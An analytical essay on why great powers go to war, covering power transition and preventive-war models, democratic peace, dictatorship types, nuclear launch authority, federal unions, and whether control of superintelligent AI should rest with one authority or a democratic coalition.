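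Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) on pairs of the strongest countries since the 1860s. They measured power by national output and looked at about twenty years at a time. In ten cases neither country overtook the other, and none led to war. In another ten, one country overtook the other, and five led to war. As in other studies of pairs, though, a single world war counts several times.

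Half of the overtakings were peaceful, so the theory needs its second condition, dissatisfaction. The American economy passed Britain's in the 1870s, and the two countries settled their disputes and later became allies. Organski's explanation is that the United States was fairly content with the world Britain had made. That may be true, but it's easy to call a country content when you already know it didn't start a war. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by comparing a challenger's alliances with the leader's, which is a crude but independent measure.

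### The leader that expects to fall behind

A rising state has little reason to start a war, because by waiting a few years it will grow stronger and may get what it wants without fighting. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), therefore expects the declining state to attack while it is still ahead. A state that thinks its decline will be steep and unavoidable has the most to gain from fighting early.

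Copeland also thinks the number of great powers matters. When there are several, a declining state has to be much stronger than each of the others before it will risk a major war, because it may have to fight more than one of them. When there are only two, a declining state may take the risk even if it is just equal to its rival.

Organski and Copeland both blame Germany for the war of 1914, but for opposite reasons. Organski sees it as a challenger that had caught up with Britain, while Copeland sees it as the strongest military power in Europe, about to lose that position to Russia. Germany was rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia.

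### Why the two sides can't simply make a deal

Neither theory explains why the two states don't make a deal and spare themselves the damage of a war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traces this failure to a commitment problem, the same kind of problem that hurt the Baruch Plan. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is strong.

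A small example shows how this works. Two states compete for a prize worth 1 a year, such as the income from a province. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, the following year's at 0.81, and so on, so the prize is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 to a state that holds it for ever. War costs the declining state 0.5 once, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning now:

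**War now = 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5**

Next year its chance will fall to p and stay there. From then on, its rival only has to offer enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is 10p − 0.5. Seen from this year, that is worth 0.9 as much. The most the rival can do this year is hand over the whole prize, worth 1:

**Peace at best = 1 + 0.9 × (10p − 0.5)**

War pays more than this if p is below about 0.66. A drop of just four percentage points in one year is enough.

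The table shows how much the rival would have to give up this year to make peace worth 6.5 to the declining state.

| Declining state's chance next year | Value of peace from next year on | What the rival must give this year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 69% | 6.4 | 0.74 |
| 67% | 6.2 | 0.92 |
| 66% | 6.1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.45 |

In the last two rows the rival would have to give more than the whole prize, which it can't do. It would gladly promise to make up the difference in later years. A permanent 70 percent share would be worth 7 to the declining state, which is better than war, and the remaining 30 percent would be better for the rival than a 30 percent chance of winning a costly war. But if the declining state's chance of winning falls to 50 percent next year, the rival can then cut that state's share to 45 percent, and the declining state will have to accept.

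If the declining state starts with a 50 percent chance instead of 70 percent, war now is worth 4.5, and it fights if it expects its chance to fall below about 44 percent. The size of the drop therefore matters more than the starting level. A state that is far ahead and a state that is only level both stay at peace if they expect no change, and both fight if they expect a sudden drop of four to six points.

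The speed of the shift also affects whether there is a war. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 70 to 50 percent over twenty years, one point a year, the rival can keep the peace by giving up slightly more of the prize each year than it otherwise would. If the same fall happens in one year, there is a war.

The cost of war has little effect on the threshold until it becomes very large. Raising the cost tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, lowers the threshold only from 66 to 61 percent. A higher cost makes fighting now less attractive, but it also lets the rival demand more next year, which makes waiting less attractive too. Once the cost passes 6, no drop from 70 percent makes war worthwhile, because war is then worth less than 1, the rival can concede that much this year, and peace afterwards can't be worth less than nothing. In the example, cost rules out preventive war only when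 it is nearly as large as everything the state could hope to win. Few wars before 1945 threatened the attacker with losses on that scale, but a war against a country with second-strike capability does.

Fearon argues that a declining state can fight because it fears worse terms in a later peace, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He points out that Washington worried in 1990 about what Iraq could demand if it kept Kuwait and then took Saudi Arabia and its oil, though nobody there thought Iraq would then invade the United States. The two sides can also go to war without misunderstanding each other. In the example, they agree about who is stronger and each knows exactly what the other wants, so better intelligence wouldn't help them.

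War would be less likely if a rising state could give away some of its new strength. Fearon suggests that the eighteenth-century practice of compensating rivals when a state gained territory worked this way.

### Other sudden losses of power

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power also explain some wars that don't look preventive, including those that start because there's an advantage in striking first. Suppose a war between two equally strong states would destroy a tenth of the prize they're fighting over, and whichever attacks first wins 56 percent of the time. Each can expect 50.4 percent of the prize (0.56 × 0.9) by attacking first, so each needs more than half to stay at peace, and they can't both have it. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power.

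Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has by itself caused many wars. European governments in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had also believed in it during years of peace. He thinks such advantages mostly leave less room for a deal, which makes other problems more likely to end in war.

Territory can also be a source of power, so each concession weakens the state that makes it and invites another demand. Fearon found that if each concession shifts power only slightly, a rising state can take a little at a time and the other will keep giving way rather than fight. Powell shows that this changes when a single concession shifts power abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. He mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples of disputed territory that was itself militarily valuable.

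The commitment problem explains how wars start better than it explains how they end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that none of the versions available at the time explained both. In the example above, the winner keeps the prize for good, but real victories are rarely so final. Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars usually caught up within about twenty years. Germany, for example, lost in 1918 and could fight most of Europe again by 1939.

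### Who has the power and who has the benefits

What a state already has also affects whether it wants to fight. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) models two states that take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and either can attack instead of answering a proposal. Both know how strong each side is, but neither knows how willing the other is to fight.

In this model, when one state grows stronger, the weaker state becomes more likely to accept any particular demand. People who think dominance keeps the peace emphasize this effect. But the stronger state also demands more, which worries people who favour a balance of power. Powell wanted to know which effect is larger.

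The risk of war depends on how the distribution of power compares with the existing division of territory. Suppose a state holds 30 percent of a territory and would have a 30 percent chance of winning all of it in a war. On average, fighting would leave it with no more territory than it already has, and it would suffer losses, so it has no reason to attack, and neither does the other state. If the first state's chance of winning rises to 60 percent while it still holds 30 percent, it has a good deal to gain from war. The other state can offer concessions, but it doesn't know how much is enough and may offer too little.

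War is therefore least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power. An equal distribution of power is dangerous if one state holds 80 percent of the territory, and a very unequal one is safe if the stronger state already has most of what it could win. This contradicts both traditional views. It may help explain why statistical studies disagree, since most of them measure the distribution of power but not whether the division of benefits matches it.

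Powell acknowledges that the model has only two states, which rules out coalitions, and that their strength stays fixed while they bargain. The model describes the danger after power has shifted, when the stronger state wants its share, while the commitment problem describes the danger before the shift, when the state that expects to lose ground wants to act, so Organski and Copeland could each be right about some wars.

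### Germany and Russia in 1914

Germany's worry about Russia before the First World War is a well-known case of a government fearing a rival's growth. In 1914 Russia had about 170 million people and Germany about 67 million. Russia's economy was growing quickly, and French loans were paying for railways that would carry its troops to the German border. That summer Russia adopted a programme to add roughly half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917.

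Russia's railways were a particular problem for Germany because the German war plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready. If the Russians could arrive a few weeks earlier, the plan might fail. A fairly modest improvement in Russia's army could therefore greatly reduce Germany's chance of winning.

German leaders spoke of Russia's growing power in the months before the First World War. Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign ministry, later recalled that the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. In July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that the future belonged to Russia.

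Copeland goes further than most historians and argues that Germany deliberately provoked a crisis that would lead to war with Russia and made it look like Russia's fault. This summary of his case comes from Wikisum's *The Origins of Major War*, a set of student notes on his book. Keck (2014) uses Copeland's account to reject the older view that Europe stumbled into a war nobody wanted. The historian Odd Arne Westad is closer to that view in an interview described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, but he also thinks some people had decided that if war had to come, it had better come soon.

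Fearon's own evidence from July 1914 fits a German miscalculation better than a plan for war. On July 18 Jagow wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". When the Russian foreign minister warned three days later that Russia wouldn't tolerate an attack on Serbia, German leaders could dismiss it as a bluff. Bethmann also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because asking would have shown how far Germany was backing Austria-Hungary. If German leaders had already decided on war with Russia, it wouldn't have mattered much whether Russia was bluffing.

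The two explanations are compatible. A government that preferred to avoid war, but expected to lose one fought in 1917, would take larger risks in 1914 than a government that felt secure. This seems more likely than a deliberate plot, and it still makes Russia's growth an important cause of the war.

If Germany wanted a preventive war, it is hard to explain why it didn't attack Russia in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Germany would have had a far better chance of winning then than later. The worked example partly explains this, because a good chance of winning is no reason to fight unless it's about to get worse. But Russia was always likely to recover, and German officers could see that in 1905.

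The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, a remark that Fearon quotes with some approval. The claim is too sweeping, because Prussia pushed for the war of 1866 even though it had been gaining on Austria.

### Allison's sixteen rivalries

The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made the war between them inevitable. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, named this danger the Thucydides Trap. In *Destined for War* (2017) he listed sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four peaceful cases were Spain overtaking Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States overtaking Britain around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since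 1990.

Allison's figure of twelve wars in sixteen cases, or 75 percent, depends on how he chose the cases. Historians write far more about rivalries that led to great wars than about ones that ended peacefully, so a list drawn from well-known history will probably miss peaceful cases. China's economy passed Japan's around 2010 without a war, for example. If Allison missed eight such cases, the rate falls to 50 percent.

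Some of the wars on his list also fit the pattern badly. Japan's economy was only about a fifth the size of the American one in 1941, so Japan wasn't close to overtaking the United States. It attacked after an American oil embargo left its navy with about two years' supply, which looks more like a preventive war by a state that expected to weaken. Russia wasn't overtaking Britain and France before the Crimean War either. One of the peaceful cases is just as doubtful, since Britain, France and Germany were close allies after 1990 and nobody expected them to fight.

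A more basic problem is that Allison doesn't compare these rivalries with others in which neither power was rising. Great powers fought each other often before the French Revolution, and several of his rivalries lasted for decades, so two hostile neighbours in that period would probably have fought at some point whether or not one was catching up. To show that rising powers make war more likely, he would have to show that other rivals fought less often.

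Allison's list doesn't help choose between Organski and Copeland, because it includes wars that the rising power started and wars that the ruling power started. It shows that large shifts in power among rivals have often ended in war, but it can't show that three in four future shifts will. Both of the cases after 1945 ended without a war.

### Why most feared shifts don't lead to war

If a drop of four points can cause a war, it's surprising that wars aren't more common. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that economic growth rarely shifts power far enough and fast enough to cause one. In the worked example, suppose the declining state has 70 percent of the two states' combined output, and its chance of winning equals its share. If its economy grows by 2 percent a year and its rival's by 10 percent, its share falls to 68.4 percent after a year. Even with that large gap in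 growth, the drop of 1.6 points is less than half of what would cause a war.

The calculation depends on how patient the governments are. If they value next year's income at 0.97 of this year's instead of 0.9, a drop of about one point is enough to cause a war, and ordinary growth could produce a drop that size. The calculation therefore doesn't show that slow shifts are always safe.

According to Debs and Monteiro, most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes, which governments choose to start. A government that knows its rival would attack before the programme was finished has good reason not to begin. If states can see what their rivals are building, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter these programmes without a war. Russia's army programme is a difficult case for this argument. German officers knew about it and Russia went ahead anyway, perhaps because it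 counted on France to help protect it.

A rival also has to believe the threat of war before it will change its plans. The United States never threatened war over the Soviet bomb programme, and the Soviet Union went ahead with it.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. A state that can hide a weapons programme may hope to finish it before anyone reacts. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion, even when no programme exists. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main example. The United States expected a quick victory, which made it easier to act on weak evidence. Saddam Hussein had no nuclear programme by then, but he had hidden one before, and he couldn't convince Washington that he had stopped.

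## Does it matter whether power is checked inside states?

Models of bargaining between states usually treat each state as a single person who pays for a war and keeps the winnings. In a real country, the people who decide to go to war are often not the ones who fight it or pay for it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought this made wars much too easy to start.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that citizens will hesitate to start a war that requires their consent, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property can go to war for trivial reasons, because he doesn't have to give up his banquets, hunts or palaces. Kant therefore wanted republics, by which he meant governments that represent their citizens and separate the power to make laws from the power to carry them out.

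The argument is weaker when a government can shift the burden of war onto people who have no say, by borrowing the money, sending volunteers instead of conscripts, or fighting far from home. The people it attacks also have no vote in the decision.

### Do democracies fight each other?

Democracies rarely fight wars against each other. Levy, in *Domestic Politics and War*, wrote in the 1980s that this came as close as anything to an empirical law in international relations. Whether any wars count as exceptions depends on definitions. Spain had an elected parliament when it fought the United States in 1898, but its governments arranged the election results. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999.

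Before 1945 there were so few democracies that the lack of wars between them could easily have been luck. Suppose 10 of a world's 50 countries are democracies. Only 45 of the 1,225 possible pairs of countries then consist of two democracies. If 30 pairs went to war at random, we'd expect about one of them to be a pair of democracies, and the chance of none would be roughly one in three. If 25 of the 50 countries were democracies, we'd expect about seven such pairs at war, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 5,000. So the convincing evidence comes mostly from the decades after 1945, when democracies became common.

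Kant's argument doesn't explain the pattern very well, because Britain, France and the United States have often fought countries that weren't democracies, even though their citizens had to pay for those wars too. One possible explanation is that elected leaders expect each other to compromise. Another is that open debate shows foreign governments what a democracy will fight for, which makes bluffing harder. A third is that elected leaders fear losing office after a defeat, so they fight hard once at war and avoid attacking strong opponents, including other democracies, which would fight just as hard.

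Good Authority, a political science website, reports that autocracies are more likely than democracies to start risky wars and lose them, which supports part of this last explanation. But Desch reviewed major wars since 1815 in *Democracy and Victory* and concluded that the type of government makes little difference to who wins.

*Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes* (McDonald 2015) argues that the great powers brought about the peace that is credited to democracy. When they settle a large war, they create new states, decide which states will lead others, and influence which governments take power. After 1945, for example, the United States occupied Japan and western Germany, helped turn both into democracies, and promised to defend them. On this account, democracy and peace go together because the same dominant country promoted both. McDonald found that the statistical link between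 the two varies a good deal from one great-power order to the next, which is hard to explain if democratic institutions alone keep the peace.

He is probably right that many researchers have overstated the effect of elections. But American leadership didn't always keep the peace among non-democracies. In 1969 El Salvador and Honduras, both ruled by military officers and firmly in the American sphere, fought a short war that killed a few thousand people. Democracy may have contributed something to peace that American power alone did not.

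Even a perfect peace among democracies would not have prevented either world war, since a democracy can't stop a dictator from attacking. Checks at home can also slow a democracy's preparations for war. In August 1941, with most of Europe under German control, a bill to extend the service of drafted soldiers passed the US House of Representatives by a single vote.

### Which dictators start wars

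Some dictators are freer than others to start wars. Some can lose power if a war goes badly, while others face nobody who could remove them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared them in a paper, *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), and a book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014).

Weeks classified dictatorships by whether insiders could remove the leader and whether the people who mattered were civilians or military officers, building on an earlier classification by Barbara Geddes. The table gives her results as reviewers of her book describe them in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016). A dispute here means a threat or use of force against another country.

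| Type | Can insiders remove the leader? | Example | How often it starts disputes | How it does in wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (civilian party regime) | Yes | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | About as often as democracies | About as well as democracies |
| Junta (military officers) | Yes | Argentina in 1982 | More often than democracies | Lost three of eight |
| Boss (civilian ruler) | No | Saddam Hussein's Iraq | More often than democracies | Loses more often than democracies |
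| Strongman (military ruler) | No | Nasser's Egypt | Most often | Loses more often than democracies |

Bosses and strongmen also tend to stay in power after a defeat, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991. They can risk war because other people suffer the consequences when they lose.

The figures for juntas depend on how one counts Japan's wars. Alex Weisiger, one of the reviewers, points out that Japan fought four of the eight junta wars. Weeks counts the Pacific War as a loss and the other three as draws. If Japan also lost its war in China and its 1939 border war with the Soviet Union, juntas lost five of eight. If all four were a single war, juntas lost three of five. Either way, their record would look much like the personal dictators' record.

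Her four types also leave out most dictatorships. They cover about 2,050 country-years between 1945 and 2000. New or unstable regimes account for about 1,475 more, and other stable regimes, mostly monarchies, account for nearly as many. Iran and the Gulf monarchies are missing because Geddes hadn't coded them, even though clerics or royal relatives can restrain a ruler much as party officials do.

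In a preliminary check, Weisiger found that non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, were mostly responsible for the caution seen in machines overall. This counts against ideology as the explanation, which was plausible because communist states make up more than 60 percent of the machine years and a leader who believes that history is on his side has little reason to risk a war.

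Hein Goemans, another reviewer, raises the more basic objection that insiders can push a leader into a war. General Leopoldo Galtieri came to power in Argentina with the support of the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, who wanted the Falkland Islands in return. Nearly two-fifths of the South American leaders who left office between 1945 and 1982 did so irregularly, for example in a coup, and most of those ended up in exile, in prison or dead. Galtieri may therefore have thought it safer to invade the islands than to disappoint Anaya.

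### Hitler and Stalin

In UW–Madison's interview *Jessica Weeks*, Weeks names Hitler and Stalin as unchecked leaders. Hitler's cabinet met for the last time in February 1938, the month he took personal command of the armed forces. That summer the army's chief of staff, Ludwig Beck, tried to get the other generals to resign with him rather than attack Czechoslovakia. They refused, and he resigned alone. In June 1941 Hitler invaded the Soviet Union while still fighting Britain, and in December he declared war on the United States. He didn't need anybody's consent for either decision. The invasion led to the deaths of about 27 million Soviet citizens.

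Stalin had killed or dismissed much of his officer corps by the time he invaded Finland in November 1939. He expected to win within weeks, but the war lasted over three months and killed more than 120,000 Soviet soldiers. His subordinates feared him, which made it hard for him to learn anything he didn't already believe. In 1941 he got many warnings that Germany was about to attack, but the head of military intelligence knew what Stalin wanted to hear and labelled some of the best reports as disinformation.

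Two of the worst rulers in history can't show how an average dictator behaves. Nobody could easily remove Francisco Franco of Spain either, and he kept his country out of the Second World War even though Hitler wanted it to join. But when one person controls a state, the decision to go to war depends on that person's judgement, and the harm done by a few terrible rulers can outweigh the restraint of dozens of cautious ones.

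### When every faction gets its war

Spreading power among more people may not always reduce the danger, even though Hitler's example suggests that it would. The American political scientist Jack Snyder explained why in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He studied governments in which a few groups, such as the army, the navy and heavy industry, shared power without having to answer to the public. Each group wanted its own kind of expansion, but none was strong enough to get its way alone, so they supported each other's plans.

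Suppose there are three factions, and each has a project that would bring it 5 and cost the country 9. Each faction would pay 1 of each project's cost, and the rest of the public would pay 6. A faction that supports another's project and gets nothing back loses 1. But if all three support each other's projects, each gains 5, pays 3 and comes out 2 ahead. The rest of the public loses 18, so the country is 12 worse off.

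The trade works only because the public isn't part of it. This resembles Kant's argument, but it applies to a committee as well as a king.

In foreign policy the damage can be even larger, since each project may create a new enemy and the country may have to fight them all at once. Snyder also thought that factions invent reasons for expansion, such as the claim that enemies will back down if threatened, and that the next generation of leaders may believe them. He expected democracies to do better because voters who suffer from failed expansion can remove the people responsible. A ruling party with firm central control can also refuse a faction's project, since its leaders have to worry about the whole country.

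Imperial Germany before 1914 fits this quite well. Landowners got grain tariffs, which angered Russia, and industrialists and the navy got battleships, which angered Britain. The army's plan to invade Belgium made it harder for German diplomats to keep Britain neutral. Alexander Downes quotes Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor until 1909, as saying that diplomacy had to adjust to the plan. The elected parliament, the Reichstag, couldn't remove the chancellor. Bethmann Hollweg stayed in office after it voted no confidence in him by 293 to 54 in December 1913.

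More power for the Reichstag might not have prevented the war, however. In August 1914 it voted unanimously to pay for it.

### Japan from 1931 to 1941

Japan is the best example of a country that drifted into a catastrophic war without a dictator. Under its constitution of 1889, the army and navy answered only to the emperor, who rarely overruled them. Each service also supplied a cabinet minister and could bring down a government by withdrawing him or refusing to name a successor.

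On September 18, 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force in Manchuria, blew up a short piece of railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese, and began to occupy the region. Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijirō told the army not to escalate, but the officers ignored him, and the commander in Korea sent troops across the border without orders. The cabinet gave in and paid for the operation. Nobody seriously punished the officers, so others learned that they could do the same. In May 1932, young naval officers murdered the next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi.

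Japan's army was mainly preparing to fight the Soviet Union, while its navy wanted to expand south towards the oil of the Dutch East Indies, which could mean fighting Britain and the United States. In 1936 the government adopted a policy that endorsed expansion in both directions, and each service used it to ask for more money.

Neither plan called for a long war in China. But in July 1937, after Japanese and Chinese troops clashed near Beijing, Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro sent reinforcements and the fighting spread. Ishiwara Kanji, who had ignored Tokyo when he helped plan the seizure of Manchuria, was now on the general staff. He warned that the army would get bogged down in China, but younger officers ignored him. The war killed more than ten million Chinese people.

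By 1941 the Japanese army wouldn't leave China, and the government needed oil to keep fighting there. In July Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina, and the United States cut off the oil. Prime Minister Konoe hoped to negotiate, but the army minister, Tōjō Hideki, refused to withdraw from China. The navy's leaders doubted that they could win a long war against the United States. But they had spent years demanding ships and steel for such a war, and in October the navy minister left the decision to Konoe instead of admitting openly that the navy wasn't ready. Konoe resigned and Tōjō replaced him. On December 1 the leaders met in front of the emperor and agreed on war.

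Many people in Tokyo could block a decision, but mostly only a decision to retreat. The army could veto a withdrawal from China, but civilians had no such power over an advance.

Even a united government might have attacked before its oil ran out, but that wouldn't explain how Japan got into that position. Japan's government had started the war by committee, and ending it was just as hard. In August 1945, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack, the six men of the supreme war council split evenly over the terms of surrender. The emperor had to decide, and his authority helped to stop the war.

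Weeks classifies Japan as a machine in 1931 and a junta by 1937. Downes objects that Japan's constitution hadn't changed, and that throughout the 1930s civilians led several governments and the military could remove them. Weeks replies that she looks at who can punish the leader, not at whether the leader is an officer. That makes sense, but it means counting checks isn't enough, because officers who want a war can punish a leader for avoiding one.

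### Who can order a nuclear launch?

Decisions about using nuclear weapons are difficult to spread among more people, because there may be no time to consult them. A missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. The president might have under ten minutes to decide.

The American president can order a nuclear attack alone. Advisers may object and officers may refuse an illegal order, but neither Congress nor the secretary of defense has a veto. This arrangement began partly as a restraint on the military. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be used without his permission, which took the decision away from the commanders in the Pacific.

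In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack had cut them off from Washington. Without that permission, the Soviet Union might have prevented retaliation by killing a few people in the capital. But delegation meant that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake. In the 1960s the United States began to fit many of its weapons with locks that open only with a code.

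A government wants its weapons always to work when it properly orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Most changes that help with one of these goals make the other harder to achieve. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose each of two officials has a 10 percent chance of wrongly ordering a launch in a false alarm, and a 10 percent chance of being dead or unreachable in a real attack.

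| Rule | Chance of launching in a false alarm | Chance of failing to respond to a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Either can decide alone | 19% | 1% |

These figures hold only if the officials make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same faulty radar screen, a second signature adds much less protection.

The dilemma is less severe for a government considering a first strike, because it isn't under attack and usually has time to ask somebody else. In 2017 two Democrats in Congress, Ted Lieu and Edward Markey, proposed a law that would have stopped the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war, but it didn't pass. Critics of such proposals worry that allies would trust American promises less if Congress had to vote before the president could defend them with nuclear weapons.

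Even retaliation doesn't always require a decision within minutes. A president with second-strike capability, such as submarines that will survive an attack, can wait to find out whether a reported attack is real. The argument for letting one person decide that quickly is therefore strongest for the weapons that are easiest to destroy, such as missiles in fixed silos.

### Armed states bound together

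The political theorist Daniel Deudney considers it a kind of despotism to let one person decide on nuclear war. He doesn't think it is safe to leave many armed states to watch each other, either. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he describes a third arrangement, in which states keep some of their arms but bind themselves together so that no member, and no central government, can dominate the rest. He calls it negarchy, to distinguish it from anarchy, where nobody has authority over the states, and hierarchy, where one ruler does.

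His main example is the American union from the drafting of the Constitution in 1787 to the Civil War. Each state kept its own militia. The federal government could make war and treaties, but in 1860 it had an army of only about 16,000 soldiers, most of them in the West. Congress, the president and the courts could restrain one another, and the states had equal votes in the Senate. A state that tried to conquer its neighbour would have faced the federal government and the other states, while the militias could have opposed a president who tried to rule as a dictator.

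From 1789, when the Constitution took effect, until 1861, no U.S. state fought a war against another, though there were serious disputes. In 1835 Ohio and the Michigan Territory both called up militiamen over a strip of land around Toledo. One man was stabbed before Congress settled the dispute by giving Toledo to Ohio and a larger area farther north to Michigan. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders and began to raise troops. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force, and Congress authorized it but also lowered the tariff.

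That's 72 years of peace, nearly twice as long as Europe's great powers managed under the Concert. If war had been as likely among the American states as Fearon's figures show it was among those powers between 1815 and 1913, the states would have had about a 6 percent chance of going 72 years without one. But they had a common language, plenty of land to expand into and no strong neighbour on the continent, so under almost any constitution they might have fought less than the Europeans did.

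The peace also covered only the union's members. The United States took land from Native American nations by force and fought a war for much of Mexico's territory. In 1860 the states held about four million people in slavery, and the Constitution, which enslaved people had no part in making, required free states to return anyone who escaped.

The union broke down over slavery, and the breakdown resembled the commitment problem between rising and declining powers. Slave and free states had been equal in number for most of the first half of the century, which let the South block laws in the Senate. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states, and the North was growing faster. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency with almost no Southern votes. Early in 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states where it existed, and Lincoln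 said he didn't object. Seven states had already left, and their leaders didn't believe a growing Northern majority would keep such a promise.

The American Civil War killed between 620,000 and 750,000 soldiers, at least 2 percent of the population. The same share of today's population would be about seven million people. Leaving arms with the states made the war easier to fight, because the Confederacy could start with existing militias and weapons seized from federal arsenals. The federal army was too small to deter the Confederacy.

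Deudney's defenders can say that slavery made the union a poor example of his idea, since half of its members were tyrannies for many of their people. That's a fair point, but one could say that any union that collapsed had lacked something important. The Swiss cantons, which also kept their own troops in a loose league, provide a little more evidence. They fought several civil wars, the last in 1847. It lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people, and the Swiss then adopted a federal constitution with a stronger central government.

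Both unions kept the peace for long periods before eventually having a civil war. Neither has had another since, but in each country the longer peace came after the central government had gained more power over its members. In the United States, that peace has lasted more than 160 years, under an arrangement much closer to hierarchy than the one Deudney admires.

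## Does history support giving advanced AI to one leader or one shared project?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Some people who expect it think a single authority should control it, but they disagree about which one, with proposals such as a world government, the United States with its allies, or a joint project of many countries. Supporters of a world government cite the fact that governments ended most private violence. Those who favor the United States and its allies cite the peace among the great powers under Western dominance after 1991. Supporters of a joint project cite the United States' 1946 offer to place atomic energy under an international authority.

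### One authority for the whole world

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word *singleton* for a world with a single top decision-making authority that can prevent challenges to itself. That authority could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Bostrom noted that human societies had grown from small bands into chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and he thought a single world authority might come next.

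Bostrom gave a reason for wanting one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If anybody could build an atomic bomb from household materials, and one person in ten million wanted to use one, the world would have about 800 would-be bombers and no city would be safe for long. He argued that surviving such an invention would take policing thorough enough to stop any individual and a global authority strong enough to stop any state. He didn't claim that these powers would be worth having on balance, since a tyrant could use them too.

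The history of government supports his argument about individuals better than his argument about states. Rulers suppressed feuds and private wars, as Ian Morris argues, but they were far stronger than the people they disarmed. No one is that much stronger than the United States or China, and either could respond with nuclear weapons to an attempt to disarm it.

A world authority would have no neighbouring states to maintain order in part of the world if it collapsed, or to take in people who fled from it. A superintelligent police force might prevent a collapse, but it could also keep a bad government in power indefinitely. Past empires offer no evidence about this, because none had such a tool.

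In a 2025 working paper, Bostrom proposed a much looser arrangement in which private companies would build advanced AI under government regulation and let investors all over the world buy shares.

### A lead for the democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the United States should reach superintelligence before China. He thought a lead of a year or two might be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq was in 1991. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment to work on safety.

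Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out a similar plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, keep the best chips from its adversaries and gain "robust military superiority". It would then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites both phrases as reasons China and Russia might fear for their security.

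Hatz describes a related proposal from the same year, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and limit non-member countries' access to chips and other essentials.

Amodei's emphasis has changed. In January 2026 he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but he also warned that democratic governments could turn powerful AI on their own citizens. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund with the same name as his essay.

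President Trump's view is now closer to the 2024 essays than Amodei's is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Why a race is unlike a settled lead

The quiet periods after 1815 and 1991 began when the leading state had won. France had lost a long war, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Wohlforth thought other governments accepted American dominance because they couldn't hope to overturn it. But a government that is a few months behind in AI can hope to catch up, steal the leader's work or disrupt it. It also has a strong reason to try if it believes the leader will soon be able to disarm it, because even a small, sudden loss of power can make war look better than waiting.

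The years from 1945 to 1949 are a closer match. Only the United States had nuclear weapons, which many people expected to decide the next war, and the Soviet Union knew this. The two countries didn't fight, which counts in favour of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. But the monopoly soon ended, and the United States could have kept it only by attacking the Soviet Union.

An eternal 1991 might be safe for China but still quite dangerous for countries like Iraq. In 1991, Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, so the coalition could beat it easily. The wars that Monteiro counts over the next two decades were also against much weaker opponents.

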